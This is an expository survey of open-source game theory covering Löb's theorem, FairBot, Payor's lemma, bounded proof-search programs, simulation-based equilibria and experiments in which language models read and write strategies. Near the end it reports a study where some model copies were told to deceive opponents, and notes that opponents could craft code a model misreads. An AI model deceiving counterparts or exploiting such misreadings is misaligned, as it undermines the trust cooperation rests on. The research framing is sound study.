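An agent that wants to trust its own system needs □P → P for every sentence P, including the false ones. If PA can refute P, then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA does not prove P. That claim implies that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

FairBot's cooperation requires □P → P only for a single sentence P about what the programs do. PA can prove this implication from the code without assuming that PA is reliable, because the programs make P true if they find a proof of it.

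An ordinary safety proof has no such effect. A proof that a bridge can carry ten tonnes does not help hold the bridge up. If agent B proves that an action serves A's goal, B will take the action, but the proof does not make the action serve the goal. A wants proofs to be linked to the results of B's actions, but B's code links them only to the actions themselves.

The condition for reusing Löb's theorem is therefore that P be self-fulfilling, meaning that a proof of P triggers whatever makes P true. P need not be desirable. For example, suppose two programs each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other defects against them. Both will defect, even though they sound more generous than FairBot because they give their opponents the benefit of the doubt. If A is "the first program defects" and B is "the second program defects", the programs' code gives □A → B and □B → A, and the five-line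 proof derives both A and B.

Barasz and colleagues observe that mutual cooperation and mutual defection would each be a consistent outcome between two FairBots. They end up cooperating because FairBot cooperates when it proves that its opponent will cooperate. The designer of such a program therefore has to be careful about which action a proof triggers and which is the default.

### Payor's lemma

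James Payor's lemma gives another way to prove cooperation. It states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates". The inner implication, □x → x, then means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. The lemma assumes that everyone cooperates if the group can verify that it is trustworthy.

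The proof is short enough to give in full:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true of any x, because whatever is true remains true under an extra condition.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

This proof uses neither introspection nor a sentence like C. The programs must still refer to themselves, because x describes what they all do, but the proof adds no further self-reference.

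A comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives another proof of the lemma, using possible-worlds models. In these models, □x is true at a world if x is true at every world reachable from it. Suppose x is false at some world u. By the lemma's assumption, □(□x → x) is also false at u, so u can reach a world v where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that v can reach a world where x is false. This contradicts □x being true at v. The proof assumes nothing about which worlds are reachable from which, so the lemma also holds in many logics that lack Löb's theorem.

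Payor's lemma does not replace Löb's theorem for FairBot, whose code gives only □x → x. The lemma covers a different program, which cooperates if and only if PA proves □x → x. Reading □P as just P shows the difference. Necessitation and distribution are still correct, so Payor's proof still works. Its assumption becomes (x → x) → x, which can hold only if x is true. FairBot's implication becomes x → x, which holds whether x is true or false. Necessitation and distribution alone therefore do not settle whether two FairBots cooperate, but Löb's theorem does.

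Löb's theorem isn't needed to show that the new programs cooperate with each other, but it still guarantees that they don't cooperate with a defector. Let x be the statement that everyone cooperates. If □P just meant P, each program would test whether x → x is true, which it always is, so the program would cooperate even with DefectBot. In PA the test is harder to pass because, by Löb's theorem, if PA proves □x → x, it also proves x. The program therefore cooperates only when PA proves that everyone will, and if PA is sound, everyone does.

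The lemma is of interest partly because people hope to extend it to programs that are uncertain about each other. *Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that Löb's theorem is unsuited to this. Under the theorem, PA can show that a proof of x would be correct only if it can prove x. Nothing similar holds for probabilities. You can be confident that your opinion about tomorrow's weather is accurate without being confident that it will rain, since you may be fairly sure that it won't.

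The same post objects that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile, because small differences in proof strength can determine whether agents cooperate. This is true of PrudentBot, which would defect against its own copy if its second test used PA instead of PA+1. FairBot is less fragile, because it tolerates quite large differences between formal systems.

*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* proposes a version of the lemma for agents that can reason about their own degrees of belief. It uses this version to derive cooperation between agents that each act once their confidence passes a threshold. The approach is still tentative. As of May 2026, LessWrong's reference entry, *Payor's Lemma*, described the probabilistic generalization only as a possibility.

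### Does the obstacle affect real reasoners?

The case for working on the Löbian obstacle assumes that a future AI would run into it. In an online exchange with people who had worked on the problem, a machine-learning researcher with experience verifying software gave two reasons to doubt this. The first was that humans predict their own future behaviour reasonably well, and nobody had explained why an AI should find this harder. The second was that programmers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no general method can decide such facts for every program.

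He also sketched how a self-modifying program might avoid the problem when replacing the part of itself that chooses actions. The program could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every transition that might occur between the groups, including some that never would. Checking the replacement against this simplified model is a finite task. The method would reject many safe replacements, but the program could pick ones that are easy to check, or accept only those that come with a proof of safety.

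One of the researchers replied that this last suggestion is the proposal that leads to the obstacle. Someone who recommends it believes that if a modification is proven safe, then it is safe. That is a good reason for a human to trust the scheme, but the AI cannot use the same reason about its own proofs. The difficulty comes from long series of AIs, not from undecidable programs. The first AI has to approve a second, knowing that the second will approve a third, and so on up to a millionth whose design the first could not understand. The first AI cannot check the millionth design against a simplified model. It needs a general argument that each AI in the series builds only safe successors, and that argument requires it to trust proofs it has not seen.

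I think this reply succeeds against the examples from software verification, but it leaves the example of human reasoning standing.

The researchers answered that ordinary human reasoning is not reliable enough. A person who tried to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to their own mind would probably either go wrong or stop early for lack of confidence. Another of the researchers argued that no formal theory yet captures the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", so there is something left to understand even if people manage without such a theory. A second critic asked why anyone should care, since an AI could extrapolate from experience, as people do, and never meet the obstacle.

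The first critic also objected that the case for the obstacle was too abstract, and that every concrete example he could think of, from AI, software verification and program analysis, suggested the opposite. The defender of the research could offer toy models that run into the obstacle, but he conceded that he could not write down a realistic AI that does, because he could not write down any realistic AI. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* justifies starting with toy models by analogy with chess. Someone who cannot explain how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power has no hope of designing a practical chess program, and self-modification might be similar. A commenter there objected that the paper's model could be one of 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of future AI, in which case work on it would almost certainly be wasted.

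*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* instead argues that any agent must believe its logic is sound before it can act on the logic's conclusions, and that this belief lies outside the logic because it concerns how the logic relates to the world. An agent with such a belief can accept proofs from others as readily as its own. A commenter replied that the agent could then trust a successor that uses the logic, but not one that also relies on the extra belief. Since the agent itself relies on that belief, it still cannot trust itself. The post's author answered that the agent does not need to prove its belief. The commenter objected that the agent's design had not changed and that the original theorem still applied to it.

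Probability offers a more substantial way out. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their design. *Understanding Trust* sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. This partly supports the critics, because the obstacle depends on the demand for proof. It also supports the researchers' view that removing the obstacle does not by itself explain when an agent can trust its successor.

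None of this affects FairBot, which is a proof-searching program by design. The obstacle's importance for real agents depends on whether they will resemble such programs.

### Logics without Löb's theorem

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) tries to escape the obstacle by changing the rules of reasoning. He studies logics of knowledge and belief, where □P means that an agent knows or believes P. Standard logics of knowledge have necessitation, distribution and introspection, which means that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. If the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge, such as C, the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem works in these logics. They also have the axiom □P → P, since nobody can know a falsehood. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every sentence, including contradictions.

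Logics of belief have no such axiom, because beliefs can be false, but many require that an agent never believe a contradiction. This requirement is enough to cause the same collapse, because it means that □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 holds, and by Löb's theorem the agent then believes that 0 = 1.

Ahrenbach responds by dropping introspection for both knowledge and belief, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it, which is arguably true of people. He keeps the axiom that knowledge is true and the requirement that beliefs be consistent. In one of his two logics, he adds that an agent believes a claim only if it considers it possible that it knows the claim. Without introspection, line 5 of Löb's proof can no longer be used, and he gives a model in which Löb's theorem fails.

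For knowledge, however, this is not enough. Take a sentence G that is equivalent to "the agent does not know G". If the agent knew G, then G would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know G, and since G is equivalent to this, G is true. This proves G, so by necessitation the agent knows G, which is a contradiction. The argument does not use introspection. Ahrenbach insists that a realistic agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge, but if the logic has to include G, his logic of knowledge is inconsistent even without Löb's theorem. The argument does not carry over to his logic of belief, because it relies on the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true.

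Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents that reason in his logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Payor's lemma suggests that they could, because its proof requires only necessitation and distribution, and his logics keep both. But the program based on the lemma was safe because of Löb's theorem, which fails in his logics. In his logic of belief, an agent can believe □x → x without believing x, so a program that cooperates because it believes □x → x might do so without expecting anyone else to cooperate. In his logic of knowledge, the agent knows □x → x for every x, so the program would cooperate with DefectBot.

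## Proof-based cooperation with limited computation

FairBot's search for a proof may never end, so a version that always makes a move must limit its search. Such a program checks every proof of up to k characters, cooperates if one shows that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", hence the name DupocBot.

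The limit breaks the earlier argument that two copies cooperate. Löb's theorem needs □P → P, which covers proofs of any length, but DupocBot's code guarantees cooperation only if there is a proof of at most k characters. The theorem also sets no bound on the length of the proof it yields, which may be too long for either program to find. For any fixed k, a proof in PA can establish what two DupocBots do by checking every candidate proof, but it would be far longer than k characters. A bounded version of the theorem has to assume only the weaker guarantee and yield a proof that fits within the limit.

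Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 percent guessed that the proof search would run out and both programs would defect. They usually reasoned that a proof of cooperation would have to contain a proof that the other program finds a proof, which would have to contain another, and so on past any limit.

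### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Critch proved the bounded version in 2016, and a journal version followed in 2019. He measures proofs in characters rather than lines because a single line can be too long for any computer to store. His proof system, S, can be PA with binary numerals and abbreviations added. In binary, a number k takes about log k characters (a billion takes 30), and with abbreviations, a proof needs to write out a long expression only once. The notation □ₖP means that P has a proof in S of at most k characters.

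The theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on k, such as "two DupocBots with limit k cooperate". In the case that matters for DupocBot, it says:

If S proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold beyond which S proves p(k) for every k.

The proof follows Löb's, but it has to keep account of lengths. The main expense is the cost of proofs about proofs. If P has a proof of n characters, S can prove that such a proof exists, and E(n) is an upper limit on how many characters this second proof needs. Now choose two smaller limits, s and t, that also grow with k. The limit s must outgrow every fixed multiple of log k, t must outgrow E(s), and k must outgrow t. A version of the diagonal lemma provides a sentence C(k) that is equivalent to "if C(k) has a proof of at most s characters, then p(k)". S can then prove each of these lines for all sufficiently large k:

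1. C(k) ↔ (□ₛC(k) → p(k)), by the choice of C(k).
2. Line 1 has a proof whose length is at most a fixed multiple of log k. One general proof covers every k, and applying it to a particular k mostly means writing k down.
3. If □ₛC(k), then the sentence "□ₛC(k) → p(k)" has a proof only slightly longer than s, by line 2.
4. □ₛC(k) → □ₜ□ₛC(k), because proving that the proof exists takes at most E(s) characters, which is less than t.
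5. □ₛC(k) → □ₖp(k). Joining the proofs from lines 3 and 4 gives a proof of p(k) with about s + t characters plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k.
6. □ₛC(k) → p(k), from line 5 and the theorem's assumption.
7. C(k), from lines 1 and 6.
8. □ₛC(k). Lines 1 to 7 are again one general proof, so applying it to a particular k takes at most a multiple of log k characters, which is less than s.
9. p(k), from lines 6 and 8.

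The result is also one general proof for all large k, so each p(k) has a proof of roughly log k characters, far below DupocBot's search limit of k characters. Both programs find this proof and cooperate. C(k) refers to its own proof directly instead of containing a copy of it, so the regress that most people expect never starts.

Line 4 accounts for the length of proofs about proofs, and line 8 shows the role of log k. A proof about two programs with limit k has to mention k, which alone takes log k characters. The argument does not specify how large the fixed multiples of log k are, so a search limit proportional to log k might always be too small. Critch's full theorem replaces the limit k in the assumption with any computable function of k that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. If E(n) is proportional to n, then (log k)² is enough.

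### Cooperation between different designs

CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. The bounded theorem also covers programs with different code, if they meet a condition Critch calls G-fairness. A program with limit k is G-fair if S proves that the program cooperates whenever there is a proof, of at most k + G(ℓ) characters, that its opponent cooperates with it. Here ℓ is the length of the opponent's code, and G is a function that raises the limit on proof length for opponents with longer code.

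The allowance is necessary because two programs can have very different limits. Suppose the first program's limit is 1,000 characters and the second's is a number with 5,000 binary digits. The first program could not write down the second's limit in 1,000 characters. But that number appears in the second program's code, so that code has at least 5,000 characters, which increases the first program's allowance. If E(n) is proportional to n, Critch's conditions permit an allowance just above 6ℓ².

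By his robust cooperation theorem, for a suitable G, any two G-fair designs cooperate with each other once both their limits exceed some threshold, even if the limits differ. The designs need not share a programming language or proof-search method. They also need not treat other opponents alike, since G-fairness requires a program to cooperate when a proof exists but leaves its behavior open otherwise. CooperateBot meets this condition trivially, so G-fairness does not protect a program from exploitation. DupocBot is protected because S is sound and DupocBot cooperates only when it has a proof.

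The threshold depends on the pair of designs, so no single limit is guaranteed to work with every G-fair opponent. An opponent must also cooperate in a way that DupocBot can verify. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot could defect against a program that always cooperates if that program's code is too tangled to analyze. They see this as an advantage, because it rewards designers for writing programs that others can analyze.

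The programs can also be probabilistic. One version of DupocBot cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. The bounded theorem again applies, so for large limits two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If q is 0.95, they both cooperate at least 90 percent of the time.

### CupodBot

CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

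If S is sound, CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Yet two CupodBots with large limits defect against each other, as their unbounded counterparts do. With "CupodBot defects against CupodBot" as p(k), the bounded theorem gives a proof of defection by the same steps that gave a proof of cooperation.

More computation therefore has opposite effects on the two designs. When k is too small for any useful proof, two CupodBots cooperate and two DupocBots defect. Once k is large enough, the CupodBots defect and the DupocBots cooperate.

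Critch and colleagues also apply this to institutions that open their internal rules to inspection. Two companies might be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If each is ready to defect once it can make that prediction, greater openness could set off a self-fulfilling prophecy of defection. Critch and colleagues therefore recommend that institutions adopt a policy like DupocBot's before revealing how they work. This is an analogy, since companies do not search for formal proofs. The paper includes a sample document in which two institutions declare that the document itself, with the attached inspection records, is sufficient evidence that both will cooperate. Its reasoning is modelled on a conjectured simpler proof of Löb's theorem, in which the whole proof refers to itself.

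### A concrete proof system

Critch left the cost function E unspecified. He argued that for real theorem-proving software it should be roughly proportional to the length of the proof, because encoding a proof and comparing its lines both take little computation. Critch and colleagues then listed this as an assumption. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) instead fix one proof system and prove a bound for it. The bound is a polynomial of degree 16, which is much weaker than a linear bound. The theorem still holds because the argument applies the bound only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and k eventually outgrows every power of log k.

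With every constant set to 1, (log k)¹⁶ is larger than k until k passes 10³². The computation needed to check proofs could be far below the bound, so this figure is weak evidence about when DupocBots start to cooperate. But it does show that the bound is little help in choosing a practical search limit.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean 4, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines, including about 96,000 for the bound on E. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, but AI agents wrote most of the code. This does not affect the validity of the proofs, because the kernel checks them all. A reader still has to trust an existing library of mathematical logic and ten definitions, which specify, for example, the length of a proof and what a program plays. Duclaux and colleagues know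 of no previous formalization of this theory with limits on proof length, although an earlier Lean project covered programs that search without limit.

Working in the concrete system also exposed a mistake about Critch and colleagues' program DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". DIMCID defects against every program once its limit is large enough, but they had answered in an exercise that it cooperates with CooperateBot. If DIMCID finds a proof of the conditional, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the conditional is true whatever the opponent does. Because a proof would make the conditional true, the bounded theorem supplies one. A program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" does not have this problem, because its cooperation makes the "if" part true and the conditional still depends on the opponent.

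### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it. An argument from symmetry might fail even though the two programs look like mirror images. Swapping C and D in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker, so the two proof searches might not correspond.

Duclaux and colleagues designed their proof system to make the symmetry exact. It adds two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which. The axiom appears in both orders, and every symbol counts as one character. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof therefore produces another valid proof of the same length. The researchers also had to name programs inside sentences so that the swap would carry over to the named programs, since an ordinary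 code number would stay the same when C and D changed places.

DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Exchanging cooperation and defection in such a proof gives a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot searches for. With equal limits, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, but DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action, so DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

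This holds for every k, with no threshold, because the argument never needs to show that a proof is short enough. It settles the conjecture for this proof system, and it would carry over to another system only if that system had the same symmetry. For large limits, the outcomes are as follows, with the row program's action first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
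| **DupocBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| **CupodBot** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

### When cooperation depends on a failed search

The Lean formalization includes an outcome table for twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with itself. Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of them. The other nine involve either DupocBot or the program that tries to prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". In these cases, the outcome depends on whether S has a short enough proof that some other search fails.

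In one of the nine, DupocBot plays CupodTrollBot, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent's code is CupodBot's. DupocBot's code is different and S proves no falsehoods, so CupodTrollBot finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot would cooperate too if it could prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates. To do so, it has to prove in at most k characters that CupodTrollBot finds no proof of up to k characters.

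A diagonal argument shows that this is not always possible. Suppose a program searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding a proof would make the proved statement false, so in a sound system the search fails. The program therefore defects, but no proof of at most k characters shows that it does. If S could always prove within k characters that such a search had failed, S would have a short proof that the program defects after all.

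DupocBot defects against CupodTrollBot if its proof about CupodTrollBot does not fit within its limit, and whether the proof fits is tied to an open question about consistency. For any fixed n, S can prove that no proof of up to n characters ends in a contradiction, because this takes only a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this takes at least n^ε characters for some positive ε, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result on whether about n characters can be enough. If DupocBot's proof fits, then about n characters are enough, so showing that the two programs cooperate would also answer the question about consistency.

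PrudentBot, which used the stronger system PA+1 to test how its opponent treats DefectBot, faces the same difficulty. In the bounded version that Duclaux and colleagues analyze, both tests use the same system and the same limit. Whether two such PrudentBots cooperate depends on whether the proof that a search failed fits within that limit. The bounded version doesn't need a stronger system, because if a particular bounded search fails, S can prove that it fails, though it may need a larger limit.

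### How large k has to be

The theorems about DupocBot prove cooperation beyond some threshold, but neither they nor the machine-checked proof gives the threshold's value. The machine-checked proof relies at several points on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a proof exists without indicating how long it is.

In September 2026, Levine posed the open problem of how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need if S has a proof of □P → P with k symbols. In the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem, the proof of □P → P contributes its own length once at line 7 and contributes again at line 9, where S has to prove that the proof of C exists. Most of the overhead therefore comes from E. To turn the theorem "from a possibility theorem into a budget", Levine asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants in a standard system.

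He also asks for an explicit threshold for two copies of DupocBot. The first step he lists is to establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem needs. This most naturally refers to the length comparisons in the proof, such as the claim in line 5 that k exceeds s + t plus a multiple of log k. For large k, this claim must be provable in S, not just true, because the argument takes place inside S. To compute a threshold, one also has to know how large k must be for the claim to hold from then on.

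The second step is to use "the repaired cooperation argument", but the problem statement does not describe the repair. It may fix a gap in Critch's 2016 proof of the robust cooperation theorem. Critch shows that once S has proved a statement about all numbers, it can also prove that each case has a short proof. The cooperation argument applies this rule to a statement that is only assumed to have a proof. This requires S itself to prove that if the general statement has a short proof, then so does each case. The gap looks easy to fix, since deriving one case from a general proof adds only a couple of lines, and S should be able to verify that. The argument for two copies of DupocBot does not use this step.

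Levine suggests, as a first experiment, running a bounded proof search in a weak system for two specific programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Even this could be slow, because the limit applies to proof length, not search time. DupocBot, as Critch and colleagues define it, tries every string in alphabetical order, and an alphabet of 100 characters already gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50. Duclaux and colleagues do not run their programs' proof searches either, but instead prove what the programs would do.

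However, the bounded theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would find it in a fraction of a second. To arrange this, the designers must know in advance what the proof will look like, and its details change with each opponent's code. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a DupocBot with a well-guided search could cooperate with a copy of itself on an ordinary home computer. They left open how much the two programs' code could differ before the search became too slow.

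## Cooperation between real programs: simulation, tournaments and language models

DupocBot cooperates only after it finds a proof about its opponent, and for many real opponents it has no practical way to find one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network, about whose output it may be impossible to prove anything useful. An alternative is to run the opponent, which anyone who has the network can do. But two programs that each begin by running the other never finish.

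### Simulation with a random stop

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) fixes this flaw by adding randomness. Its program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that action.

Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.05. The first copy runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. Each run has a 1 in 20 chance of ending the chain by cooperating outright, so the expected number of runs, counting the first, is 1/0.05 = 20. Only about 0.6 percent of chains go beyond 100 runs, and the probability that a chain never ends is zero. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it does the same, and so on back to the start, so both copies cooperate every time.

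Now suppose that one owner submits DefectBot instead. The grounded FairBot cooperates with it 5 percent of the time and otherwise copies its defection. With the payoffs used so far, DefectBot gets

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1,

while its owner would have got 2 by cooperating. For a general ε the defector gets 1 + 2ε, so with these payoffs two grounded FairBots are in equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/2.

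Unlike FairBot, the grounded version can be exploited. It averages 0.95 against DefectBot, while FairBot gets 1. Lowering ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer. If ε is 0.001, a defector gains almost nothing, but an average chain has 1,000 runs. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists potentially long running times as one of the program's weaknesses. They matter most when a single run already takes a lot of computation, as it does for a large neural network.

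Oesterheld compares the grounded FairBot to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program's random stop corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to a later one. The same method turns other strategies for repeated games into programs for a game played only once.

The outcome also depends on which action the designer has the program take outright with probability ε. If that action were defection instead of cooperation, two copies would always defect, because each would copy a defection from the end of the chain. Two DupocBots cooperate even though their default action is to defect, but their cooperation depends on Löb's theorem, unlike that of two grounded FairBots.

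### When a simulator meets a proof searcher

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs based on simulation can cooperate with programs based on proof. This matters because designers may choose different approaches, and their programs might otherwise fail to cooperate with each other even though each kind cooperates with its own.

Let P be "the grounded FairBot cooperates with DupocBot". If P has a proof, DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, P is true, because the grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot. PA can verify both steps from the code, so it proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. DupocBot finds the proof, so both programs cooperate. Löb's theorem is still essential here, although only one of the two programs searches for proofs.

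The argument ignores the limits on proof length that a real DupocBot would have. Simulation also doesn't avoid the computation needed for proof search in this pairing, because the grounded FairBot usually has to run DupocBot's entire search to find out what DupocBot does.

A different proof searcher cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against a grounded FairBot, this proof doesn't require Löb's theorem. It follows directly from the grounded FairBot's code, because the grounded FairBot copies the searcher's move, which makes the conditional true.

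PrudentBot tests whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. The grounded FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxes the test so that PrudentBot accepts an opponent that defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.05, any θ up to 0.95 lets the two programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the grounded FairBot copies it 95 percent of the time.

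Designers therefore don't have to agree on a method in advance. CliqueBot is the exception. It defects against every program in this group, and they defect against it, though the grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates outright.

### Three or more players

Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that program equilibria can yield any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. His proof relies on programs that compare text, as CliqueBot does, and these are fragile. Cooper and colleagues ask how much of the theorem still holds if programs simulate each other instead.

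Oesterheld's program already has trouble with three players. If it simulates both opponents, each run starts up to two more. When ε is 0.05, each run starts 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow forever. The program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, which keeps the chain finite but loses information it may need.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-player game. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other, or do nothing. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If only player 2 defects, player 2 gets 11, or 8 if player 1 punishes by taking 3. Punishment leaves a defecting player 2 with less than 6 only if player 3 also defects, in which case player 2 gets 5.

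Deterring player 2 therefore requires both other players to punish it. But if player 1's program simulates player 2 and the result is a defection, player 2 might have broken the agreement, or might be punishing player 3 for breaking it. Player 1's program cannot determine which of them to punish.

The solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, the program plays its opening move. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on copies of the list with numbers removed from the front. Each removal puts the simulated programs in an earlier round, so the simulations must end. Their results give the program a full history that shows who defected first. The simulated programs cannot detect that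 they are being simulated, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last.

With this shared list, simulation supports every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem in which each player gets strictly more than the others could hold them down to. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs cannot match his theorem without the list, and exactly which equilibria they can reach without it is still unknown. In the three-player example, their programs can still sustain cooperation without shared randomness, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the three players' actions.

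According to Oesterheld's 2022 note, the existing proof-based approaches are not enough to establish Tennenholtz's theorem for every number of players either, so this limit is no reason to prefer proof over simulation.

### The tournaments of 2013 and 2014

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament on the forum LessWrong in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. The entries that tried to analyze their opponents did so badly that the top three places all went to programs that ignored the code and played randomly.

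A successor tournament in 2014 used an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two programs play repeatedly. The organisers built simulation into the programming language as a protected operation, so entrants didn't have to prevent endless mutual simulation themselves.

The 2013 result illustrates how hard it is to analyze arbitrary code, but a tournament's ranking depends on who enters. The result doesn't contradict the theorems about FairBot, which concern opponents that satisfy exact conditions, but it suggests that the programs people write for themselves may not meet those conditions.

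### Language models that read and write strategies

Language models can analyze code that was not designed for analysis, but they give judgments instead of proofs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on 239 strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. A model read a strategy's source code and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each strategy to get the correct answer.

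Names such as "TitForTat" and explanatory comments could reveal the answer. The researchers therefore made two altered versions of each strategy. In the masked version, they removed the comments and made the class names meaningless. In the obfuscated version, they also replaced all the other names. The table gives accuracy for six of the twelve models. The researchers told models without built-in reasoning to reason step by step.

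| Model | Released | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | September 2024 | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models scored only a few points lower without the names, so they were mostly following the program's logic. Strategies that use randomness were significantly harder for them. All these models are more than a year old, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

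The task is also easier than FairBot's. An opponent that always cooperates doesn't react to anything, so the model only has to trace one program, without the circularity that arises when two FairBots play each other.

The errors also matter for safety. The best model was wrong about roughly one obfuscated strategy in six, and its errors depend on the opponent's code, whereas the grounded FairBot's 5 percent is the same for every opponent. If a program relied on a language model's reading of its opponent, the opponent's owner could search for code that the model misreads and submit it.

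Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each contest had ten stages. At every stage, each copy wrote a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player. From the second stage on, each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

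The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. Instead, the model reacted to that code between stages. A second model, GPT-4o, judged only 9.9 percent of the later programs to have been developed independently of the opponent's last one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat.

This makes it hard to attribute the cooperation to open code. Tit for tat responds only to moves, so it can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when players cannot see each other's programs. A one-shot game would better test whether models can use transparency as FairBot does.

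Deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents overall. The researchers also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of non-deceptive copies was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the copies that simply maximised their payoff took over.

### "Share if they would share with me"

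Glass's own experiment, described in a single-author preprint from August 2026, replaces programs with strategies written in ordinary English, which a language model interprets. One player, the dictator, has an endowment and either shares it equally with a recipient or keeps all of it. The dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the recipient's. There are nine strategies, about 500 words in all, and each plays dictator to all nine, including itself, making 81 decisions.

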